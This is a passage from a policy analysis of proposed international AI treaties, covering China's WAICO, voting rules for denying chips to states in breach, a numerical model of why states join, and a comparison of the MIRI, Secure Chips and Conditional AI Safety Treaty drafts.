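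| Finding a breach | Board, by simple majority | Council or full conference, by two-thirds | Meeting of the parties, advised by a committee of ten |
| Ordering denial | Security Council, subject to veto | Conference can suspend rights and recommend measures | Parties can restrict trade; the Fund's committee can withhold grants |

None of the three bodies controls the goods its members might withhold. Each depends on governments to pass its decisions on to companies, and an AI body would too, unless the chips had remote switches that it operated itself.

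### The organisation in Shanghai

China has already founded an intergovernmental body for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more states (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

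La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that a Chinese spokesman put the total at 38 in November, after China became the first to ratify. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Russia's government accepted it the same month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement came into force, though this may only be the date of Russia's decree.

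Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO has a Council of all its members and a Secretariat, and deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, help members build skills, coordinate strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. None of these functions involves inspecting anyone, finding a state in breach or withholding anything, so WAICO would need a new mandate to run a denial measure.

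The voting rules are fairly ordinary. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and the Council seeks consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted. Magliveras worries that if only three states have ratified, two of them can hold a valid meeting.

Members pay on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into contribution classes. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no conditions on applicants' political systems.

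On paper, WAICO is open and no member has a veto. Critics doubt its neutrality mainly because of who runs it. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, keeps the treaty documents as depositary and ratified first. Ludovika University points out that Serbia, one of its few European members, has received substantial Chinese investment. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from three experts, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China can use such a body to train officials and set standards until its own approach seems normal. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová takes a milder view in the same collection, seeing WAICO mostly as a container for projects that China was already running with individual countries. She adds that Washington's sudden licence rules for Anthropic's models may make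 China look like the steadier partner.

China wants more countries to join WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, and Beijing has also approached the European Commission. No G7 or EU state had joined when The Business Times published *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, after the late-September announcement of the American–Chinese dialogue. The EU has instead joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. A Chinese official would have the same doubts about a body that grew out of Pax Silica as a European has about WAICO.

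Even if everyone trusted its host, WAICO would be an odd choice to administer restrictions, because many of its members expect to be subject to them. Several, including Russia and Iran, are on the American list of arms-embargoed destinations. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for non-discriminatory access to computing power and models and criticised technology restrictions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO might be more useful as a representative of buyers, for instance by nominating some members of a neutral council. That would let Beijing influence decisions openly, while other governments could still outvote it.

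### An agency for AI, and what the UN has

Most proposals for an AI agency start from allied institutions. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would promote research, share benefits and check safeguards. It would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, but China is not a member of that network. The institutes would begin with joint tests and agree safeguards at the regular AI summits, and only later monitor compliance and try out audits of data centres. Starting with tests is sensible because the agency would have some technical reputation before it had to accuse anyone.

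He also notes that such an agency would have few firms to watch. The dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. An agency with auditors at those firms could follow most new advanced chips from the factory, which would reduce its need for secret intelligence. It would also need auditors in the Chinese supply chain, and it would look neutral only if those auditors had equal access.

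Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes, rather than a single inspectorate, would audit models, security and company governance above a compute threshold. The institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This network would be quick to set up, but each institute answers to a government. China would hardly see an American institute as neutral if it ordered a pause at DeepSeek, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese institute pausing OpenAI. Mixed teams that included staff from uninvolved countries would help, provided those countries had people with the right skills.

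Some proposals go further and would let an international laboratory build the models that nobody else may. One would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory, and another would do so above 10^24. If the same organisation also enforced the limit, it would have a conflict of interest, because it would gain from keeping everybody else below it. It would also own the most capable models in the world, so member states would have much more to gain from controlling its council.

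The UN's own AI bodies are neutral in most senses but have almost no power. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The experts serve in a personal capacity, and they summarise research but do not prescribe policy. Magliveras writes that these initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. At the dialogue's first session, in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs and China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

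The panel could take on part of the criteria task without any new authority over states. Adjusting the training threshold requires a yearly estimate of how much the computation needed for a given capability has fallen. If the panel published that estimate and the treaty set out the formula for applying it, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to trust the other's figure.

### One vote under four rules

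Suppose an AI treaty has a council of 20 members in two groups of ten, one for states that produce chips or host large data centres and one for all other states. Inspectors report that a state outside the council has hidden a training run, and the council must decide whether members should stop supplying that state. Six council members, all in the second group, are friends of the accused state and vote against. The other 14 vote in favour.

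| Rule | Votes needed | Result | Fewest members who can stop denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All 20 | No denial | 1 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 14 | Denial, with no vote to spare | 7 |
| Double majority | 6 in each group | No denial: 10 in one group, 4 in the other | 5, if they share a group |
| Denial stands unless three-quarters lift it | 15 to lift | Denial stands | 15 |

Deciding by consensus lets the accused state's closest ally block a decision against it. At the World Trade Organization, one member similarly blocked the adoption of an investment agreement that 126 members, more than three-quarters of the total, had joined. Van den Bossche records that the objection arose partly from unrelated grievances and that the proposal kept returning to the agenda without success.

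On a 20-member council where six members side with the accused state, a two-thirds vote for denial needs all 14 of the others. Some of those 14 may trade with the accused state and prefer to abstain. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of voting for denial, the motion passes only 23 per cent of the time (0.9^14 ≈ 0.23). If the state had three supporters instead of six, 17 members could supply the 14 votes, and the motion would pass about 92 per cent of the time. A bloc of six can therefore protect a state, even though it takes seven to block a motion outright, because one abstention among the other members is enough to defeat it.

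Votes on real councils can be this close to the threshold. In November 2016, the OPCW's Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in Syria with exactly the 28 votes it needed. The 23 votes that sent Iran's case to the Security Council in 2026 easily made a simple majority but were one short of two-thirds of the Board.

Under the double majority, the same 14 votes could win or lose depending on how the treaty groups its members. If three of the six friends were in each group, denial would pass seven to three in both. The ozone treaty could group countries by published consumption per person, and nobody doubted that refrigerators in the poorer group mattered less. A line between chip producers and the rest would put China with the United States, but Beijing would probably prefer a line that put it at the head of the developing countries. With five reliable friends in that group, it could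 block any denial it disliked.

The last rule is the most effective against states that cheat, but it also puts innocent states at the greatest risk. The chief inspector issues the order, and the accused state needs 15 votes to lift it, so its six friendly members must win over nine others. But any six hostile members can keep the order in force indefinitely, because the remaining 14 are one vote short. A council that included six American allies could in effect make a temporary denial of chips to China permanent.

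The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 used a rule of this sort to avoid the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions off got four votes out of 15, and they returned in late September. The rule worked as its drafters intended, but Russia and China, two of the main states that had to apply the sanctions, called the move void and refused to recognise them.

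Time limits would make the last rule safer. The chief inspector could order suppliers to stop at once, but the order would lapse after 60 days unless a simple majority renewed it. In the example, renewal would need 11 votes, so supporters of denial would have three to spare, while six enemies of an innocent state would need five more. The inspectors would have two months to find evidence that would convince uncommitted members. The process would still be slow for a small cluster, but much faster than 15 months.

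### Why chip producers may keep their own controls

A neutral body would make the restrictions more legitimate, as China's 2006 vote for sanctions on Iran suggests. Governments that would resent a denial ordered by the United States have a reason to enforce one based on findings by inspectors from many countries. The body should also make enforcement more consistent, because a government that wanted to spare a friend would have to do so in a recorded vote. It would help detect violations too, because states are more likely to open data centres to international staff than to a rival's officials.

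Deadlock would leave some gaps in the restrictions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of sensitive goods for export control, works by consensus and includes Russia, which has been able to block updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several partners responded by adopting matching controls on chipmaking and quantum equipment outside the arrangement. They would almost certainly do the same if an AI council stalled.

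One state can capture a neutral body without winning a vote, by blocking appointments to it. At the World Trade Organization, a dispute ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. But appointing appeal judges requires consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the appeal body could no longer sit. A losing state can still appeal, but there are no judges to hear the case. An AI body with an excellent rule on denial could fail in the same way if one founder could keep the chief inspector's post vacant, so the treaty should let the deputy take over automatically.

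The United States has already refused to let a neutral body judge its chip controls. When China challenged them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. Many governments take the same view of their own restrictions. Congress also writes much of American export law, and a president could not easily suspend it if an international council cleared a buyer.

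Exporting states have some better reasons than jealousy over sovereignty to keep their own licensing alongside a neutral body. An intelligence service that knows about a hidden cluster may be unable to prove it to the body without exposing an agent. The body would judge what a state has done, but exporters also worry about what that state will do once it has the chips. For much the same reasons, suppliers that belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention still coordinate their own export licensing through the Australia Group, and an AI treaty would probably lead to a similar group.

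The treaty could accept this but attach consequences to it. Members would have to deny supplies to any state that the body found in breach. A supplier that also refused a state with a clean record would have to publish its reasons within a fixed time, and the body could authorise the refused state to withhold something of comparable value, such as rare earths, but never to exceed the training limits. The World Trade Organization allows this kind of retaliation when a member ignores a ruling, and large economies have sometimes changed their laws because of it.

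If the body cleared a buyer, Washington might still refuse the sale and accept the consequences. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose firms make machines and memory that the American controls depend on, would face more pressure. The Dutch government, which now follows Washington's lead on ASML's exports, would find it harder to explain a refusal after a body with Dutch votes on its council had cleared the buyer. This may be American negotiators' strongest reason to prefer a body that inspects and reports but leaves decisions on denial to its members.

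## How the features combine and what they cost in enforcement

A body that only inspects and reports would suit Washington because it could keep deciding whom to supply, but it would do less to reassure Beijing. Most choices among the five features involve a similar trade-off. A change that makes the treaty easier to join often also changes what a state loses by staying out, so it helps to assess both effects together.

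### A condition for joining

Suppose a middle-sized state that buys its AI chips abroad is considering whether to join the treaty. If it stays out, members try to deny it chips and services. L is the loss it would suffer if that denial worked fully. In practice it will smuggle some chips, rent others and buy substitutes, so its loss from staying out is only e × L, where e is the share of L it still suffers.

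If it joins, it receives G, the value of any grants and supply guarantees. It pays C, the cost of complying, which includes the training runs it gives up. It also pays S, the political cost of joining what looks like a rival's scheme, such as anger at home or trouble with a powerful neighbour that has not signed. Its position inside the treaty is G − C − S and its position outside is −(e × L), so it gains by joining when

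G + e × L > C + S

The loss imposed on outsiders is e × L, and e depends on the other three parts of enforcement strength. If the rule covers 80 per cent of supply, officials apply it properly in 90 per cent of cases and inspectors catch 83 per cent of evasion, e is about 0.6 (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.83).

The condition leaves out the safety the treaty brings. A middle-sized state gets most of that safety whether or not it signs, so safety gives it little reason to sign. Safety gives the United States and China more reason to sign, because neither can have an effective treaty without the other.

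The figures below are illustrative. They show how the terms affect one another and do not estimate any real country's position.

| Design | G | e | L | C | S | G + e × L | C + S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial alone | 0 | 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Stays out |
| Conduct-based rules | 0 | 0.55 | 100 | 40 | 25 | 55 | 65 | Stays out |
| Conduct-based rules and a fund | 15 | 0.55 | 100 | 40 | 25 | 70 | 65 | Joins |
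| Conduct-based rules, China inside | 0 | 0.75 | 100 | 40 | 25 | 75 | 65 | Joins |
| Conduct-based rules and a fund, benefits leak | 15 | 0.55 | 80 | 40 | 25 | 59 | 65 | Stays out |

Conduct-based rules cut S from 40 to 25 because signing looks less like choosing a side. They also lower e slightly, since a test is slower and easier to cheat than a list of names. The shortfall halves, from 20 to 10, but the state still stays out, and would do so even if e had remained at 0.6.

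A fund worth 15 closes the gap. Bringing China into the treaty also closes it on its own, because Huawei can then no longer sell freely to outsiders and e rises to 0.75. Members would have to pay for the fund, but they would lose control over the treaty if China joined.

In the last row, members keep the fund but let non-parties use the same models and rent the same chips. The state no longer has to join to get those benefits, so L falls to 80. The grant is as large as before, but it is no longer enough to make joining the better choice.

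Rearranging the condition shows that denial would bring the state in if its effectiveness, e, exceeded (C + S − G) / L. Denial alone would have to be more than 80 per cent effective. Conduct-based rules lower that threshold to 65 per cent, and adding the fund lowers it to 50 per cent. A treaty with better terms for the joining state can therefore work with less effective export controls.

China's calculation is different because it makes AI chips. If e were 0.3 for China and the other terms stayed as they are under conduct-based rules, G would have to exceed 35 for China to join. No legislature would vote to give a rival a grant that large. A founder's seat might be enough, because it would raise G by giving China a say over American training runs and would also lower S. If the seat were worth 25 to China and cut S to 10, the terms in favor of joining would total 55 and those against would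 total 50, so China would join. Better export controls alone could bring China in only by raising e above 0.65, more than twice its assumed level.

### Which features support one another

A conduct-based criterion depends on outsiders trusting whoever judges the applications. The fall in S from 40 to 25 assumes they believe the test will be applied as written. If American officials judged every application, S might go back up to 35. The state in the third row would then compare 70 with 75 and stay out, despite the grant. The condition has no separate term for the administering body, but much of the reduction in S depends on that body.

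The fund helps with detection as well as cost, because it pays for chip registers that show when chips go missing on the way to an outsider. When L is 100, each 0.01 increase in e is worth one unit to the treaty, so a fund that raised e from 0.55 to 0.60 would add five units on top of the grant itself.

China's membership could make an access guarantee more believable. If Washington cut off a member without a finding of breach, the member could buy from Huawei, and if Beijing did so, it could buy from Nvidia. Each government would risk losing a customer to the other by refusing sales arbitrarily. For this to work, the treaty would have to let the second supplier sell until the administering body found a breach, and require both to stop once it did.

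Hardware can link the guarantee to the administering body. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after several parties approve it with cryptographic signatures. Suppose the buyer, the supplier's government and the administering body each held a key, and any two could approve a run. The supplier's government could not block a permitted run alone, and the buyer could not start a forbidden one alone. Engineers have not yet shown that such chips can resist tampering by a determined state.

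### Which features conflict

An exemption for outsiders that comply, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, also lets the state in the example keep to the limits without signing. This costs it C, or 40, compared with 55 for defying the treaty and 50 (40 + 25 − 15) for joining with the fund, so it will comply without signing. For safety this is nearly as good as membership, but the treaty loses a government that might have paid dues or supplied inspectors. The state will sign only if G exceeds S, which means a grant or guarantee worth more than 25. Members should probably accept compliance without a signature rather than pay that much to get one.

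China's seat can weaken the neutral body. A founder that can veto findings will use its veto to protect friends, so the 0.75 in the table would hold only for states without a patron. If e were 0.4 for a state that Beijing or Washington protected, that state would compare 40 with 65 and stay out. Founders could instead have a strong say over the criteria and the budget but no veto over findings. The MIRI draft also includes others in a modest way, by letting its Executive Council invite selected members to join its deliberations and see sensitive information, but not vote.

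Bringing China in may also raise S for third countries that dislike joint rule by two powers. In the fourth row, S could rise from 25 to just under 35 without changing the state's decision. India might well be past that threshold, but a small exporter that trades heavily with both powers probably would not be.

Inspections create two further conflicts. Scher and colleagues admit that lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could hurt the treaty if members thought it unfair. Members would have some reason to think so, since the biggest military users of AI also control the Council. The draft also requires members to offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. Insiders could expose a hidden project that no satellite would find, so the clause might improve detection at little expense. But a Chinese security official would see it as an invitation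 for the country's best AI researchers to leave with what they know, and American officials would see an offer of asylum in China the same way.

### Three proposals side by side

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would conduct audits. The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and test models at intervals during training, with access to the models' internal workings, but member governments would have to enforce any pause.

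Accredited private firms would audit security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing those customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, and suggest that inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between states.

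| Feature | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct-based criterion | One set of training limits for members, but access to chips depends on membership | Yes; a state that an international agency finds compliant may buy advanced chips, and one that fails can reapply | One threshold for all members, with no supply rule attached |
| China as founding member | Yes, with a veto | Unlikely; an agency of American allies is expected | Membership required, but no founder's privileges specified |
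| Fund | None; the Council's members pay the regular budget | None; the linked agency would promote benefit sharing | None; named as a promising kind of incentive |
| Access guarantee | Presumption of approval for chip sales, with no duty to sell | Permission to buy, with no duty to sell | None |
| Neutral administering body | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | An international agency, probably made up of allies | A network of national institutes, perhaps with international inspectors |
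| Denial of non-parties | Presumption of denial for chips and equipment | Advanced chips withheld from states not found compliant | None |

None of the three proposals includes a fund or obliges anyone to supply anything, so G is small in all of them. The MIRI draft relies on a high e, which it gets by including China. Its weakness is S, since all other states must accept rules that two governments can change without them. The Secure Chips Agreement has the best test for access, but without China its e would fall as Chinese chips reached other markets.

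The Conditional AI Safety Treaty imposes no loss on countries that stay out, so L is zero. C may also be tiny, because most countries have no developer above the threshold. Those countries could sign easily but would have little to enforce. A country with such a developer would face a real C and lose nothing by staying out. Scholefield and colleagues seem aware of this problem. They conclude that trade and benefit sharing are the most promising incentives, though their treaty includes neither. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, which found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had means of enforcement.

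An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposes strict, equal rules without any incentives. It sets a ban at 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, and requires safeguards from 10^21. The ban also covers possessing and using models above the limit, so American and Chinese companies would have to switch off their best systems, which the MIRI draft would let them keep.

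In that respect Miotti's treaty is fairer to latecomers than any of the three in the table. But it has no trade measure against non-parties, leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations, and commits members only to work in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI. The countries with the most to give up would get nothing in return except safety, so they would have to be very worried before they signed.

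A treaty could combine the proposals by using Belfield's test to decide who may buy chips, keeping China's place in the MIRI draft but removing China's veto over findings, and adding grants for monitoring. In the example, conduct-based rules, the fund and China's membership together give 15 + 75 = 90 against 65. If a leak cut L to 80, the total would still be higher, at 15 + 60 = 75.

### An order of adoption

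Governments do not have to adopt all these features at once. Scholefield and colleagues report that José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue for a framework convention, a broad treaty whose details come in later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. The ozone regime grew this way, with a framework convention in 1985, the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and the fund in 1990. Scher and colleagues also expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their plan, as happened with nuclear weapons.

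They sketch one possible path, which they call hypothetical rather than a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The two governments would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. At this stage, countries could also begin to pool resources so that others benefited from AI without building it all themselves. Next, the two governments would test ways to verify how chips are used. The full treaty, with its trade restrictions, would take effect only after that.

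On this path, some benefits would arrive before the treaty's denial measures. Belfield's phases reverse this order, with registries, audits and chip features first and the conduct test last. S would then stay at 40 for years while countries that felt threatened looked for other suppliers.

The delay weakens the incentive to join. Suppose that outsiders' efforts to replace the denied goods cut e by 0.05 a year. The combination of conduct-based rules and a fund starts with e at 0.55 and needs it above 0.50 to attract the state, so it stops working after one year. Conduct-based rules with China inside start at 0.75 and need more than 0.65, so they work for two years. All three features together start at 0.75 and need more than 0.50, so they work for five.

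The features themselves suggest the following order:

1. **China joins the drafting.** Members can add a fund or a guarantee later, but they cannot make a state a founder after the fact.
2. **The drafters publish the conduct test and choose the judge.** Governments can then see what they would have to do before anyone denies them anything under the treaty.
3. **Verification begins with the easiest methods.** Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally hardware in the chips. Grants should start at the same time, since they pay for the record-keepers.
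4. **Members open hosted services, then deliver chips.** A supplier can withdraw a hosted service quickly if a buyer cheats, so it can offer one before inspectors are fully in place.
5. **The ban on supplying non-parties starts on a fixed date.** By then outsiders have had a real offer to refuse.

Leaving the export ban until last gives outsiders time to stockpile chips. Belfield thinks old chips lose their value too fast for this to matter, but a treaty that limits training well below the frontier makes them more useful to a cheat. The notice period should therefore be months rather than the several years that the Montreal Protocol allowed before its export ban. Washington would be unlikely to lift its existing controls during the talks, but it could agree not to tighten them while China agreed not to tighten its own controls on rare earths.

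Members also have to consider what keeps a state in the treaty. If the fund in the example paid most of its money in the first three years and G then fell to 5, the state would compare 60 with 65 and want to leave. A treaty can prevent this by continuing to pay for inspectors, or by having a supply guarantee take over as the grants run down. The MIRI draft instead deters departure by requiring a state that leaves to give up its chip clusters. That protects other members but raises S at the start, because governments hesitate to enter an arrangement that is hard to leave.

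### The carbon border charge and the objection from motive

The numbers above assume that better rules lower S. A sceptic could reply that states judge rules by who makes them and why, whatever the wording. The European Union's carbon border charge (the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism) supports this view, since India and China call it unfair even though it uses one method for almost every country.

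The charge has applied since January 2026 to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. European producers of these goods must hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Without a charge at the border, production could move to countries that do not price carbon. Importers must therefore buy certificates at the European permit price, minus any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. The charge phases in until 2034, as European producers lose their free permits.

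Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the European carbon price is €75 a tonne and a Chinese mill has already paid €10 a tonne at home. Once the system is fully in place, the importer will owe 2 × (75 − 10) = €130. With the €20 paid in China, the total is €150, the same as a European mill with the same emissions would pay. Because the charge depends on emissions, a low-emission Indian mill would pay less than a high-emission German one.

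Indian ministers have nevertheless attacked the charge as a trade barrier. In 2024 China, on behalf of a group that also includes India, Brazil and South Africa, asked the UN climate talks to put "unilateral restrictive trade measures" on the agenda. They argue that rich countries caused most of the warming so far and that climate treaties have long expected those countries to do more. Indian steel is also more carbon-intensive than European steel, so the same carbon price costs Indian producers more. The EU also wrote the rules alone and collects the €130.

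A conduct-based criterion does not address most of these complaints. The carbon charge applies a common test, but China and India did not help draft it, no international body judges disputes over the figures, and no fund returns the revenue to the countries that pay it. An AI treaty with only the first feature would match the second row of the table, where S is lower but the state still stays out. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol despite its trade restrictions once it offered them money and more time.

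The charge has also changed what countries do. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and India is setting up a market of its own. Both had other reasons, but a government that prices carbon at home keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. India has complained about the charge, but in January 2026 it concluded a trade agreement with the EU that left the charge in place.

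This reply is weaker for AI, because a carbon price leaves a country with its steel industry and some extra revenue, whereas an AI treaty requires it to forgo a capability that it may think decisive in war. Some of the suspicion is also accurate. When American officials say that they want to keep their lead, a Chinese negotiator has good reason to think that the treaty is partly connected to that goal.

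Distrust also lowers G, because a promise is worth less from a government that may break it. If the 15 units in the third row are a supply guarantee, and the state thinks suppliers will keep it with probability q, the condition becomes 15 × q + 55 > 65. The state joins only if q is above two-thirds. Hosted services and future sales depend on suppliers keeping their promises, so a distrustful state will ask instead for cash in advance or chips delivered up front, which are the hardest benefits for suppliers to take back.

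A good enough package could still persuade a middle-sized state to join, even if it suspected a bad motive. With the fund and China's membership in place, the state joins as long as S is below 50, a higher threshold than under denial alone. China's calculation leaves a much smaller margin. The most persuasive offer to Beijing would probably be a concession from Washington, such as giving up the lead that the MIRI draft would freeze or the secrecy of its own data centres. If Washington refuses to give up anything, Beijing may conclude that the aim is containment, even if the test for buying chips is fair.

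### Whether every concession weakens denial

Many in Washington would make the opposite objection, that each feature makes denial slower, leakier or easier to escape, so a treaty full of concessions would end up protecting the states it was meant to stop. The table partly supports this, since conduct-based rules lower e and leaked benefits lower L.

But a harsher rule that nobody joins leaves more computing unsupervised. Suppose ten states each want 100 units of computing. Under strict denial, with e at 0.6, all ten stay out and each obtains 40 units, so 400 units are unsupervised. Under the gentler treaty, e is 0.55, so each outsider obtains 45. If six states join and each hides 5 units from inspectors, the unsupervised total is 4 × 45 + 6 × 5 = 210. With only two members, it is 8 × 45 + 2 × 5 = 370, which is still below 400.

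Concessions also differ in how much they weaken enforcement. A grant for seals and cameras does almost nothing to help a forbidden training run. Belfield suggests that suppliers could sell chips with limited networking to countries that would not get ordinary ones, since a buyer could not easily link them into a large cluster. Giving a state a role in drafting supplies it with no chips. Unrestricted chips, unpublished model weights and a veto over findings can each help a state that intends to cheat. A treaty that offered only the concessions least useful to cheaters could gain more from them than it loses in enforcement.

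Members that leave could undo the reduction in unsupervised computing. The six states in the example have 100 units each. If two of them left and kept their chips, unsupervised computing would return to 400 units, and each of the two would have 100 units instead of the 40 it would have had under strict denial. A large training run needs chips in one place, so two states with 100 units each may be more dangerous than ten with 40 each.

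How much this matters depends on the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. If the harm from AI grows gradually with the amount of unsupervised computing, a treaty that halves that amount does a lot of good. Scher and colleagues think that a single project anywhere could cause human extinction, so none can be allowed to succeed. On their view, the best-equipped state that still intends to cheat matters far more than the average one. They would accept a smaller membership or a harsher rule if it kept that state from getting enough chips.

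They suggest some ways to reduce the risk that a member leaves, although their draft does not require them. The United States and China could each hold a switch that would permanently disable the other's clusters. Alternatively, members could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. A middle-sized state that already rents computing abroad might accept this in return for guaranteed supply. The United States and China, which have the most chips, would be the least willing to put them in another country.
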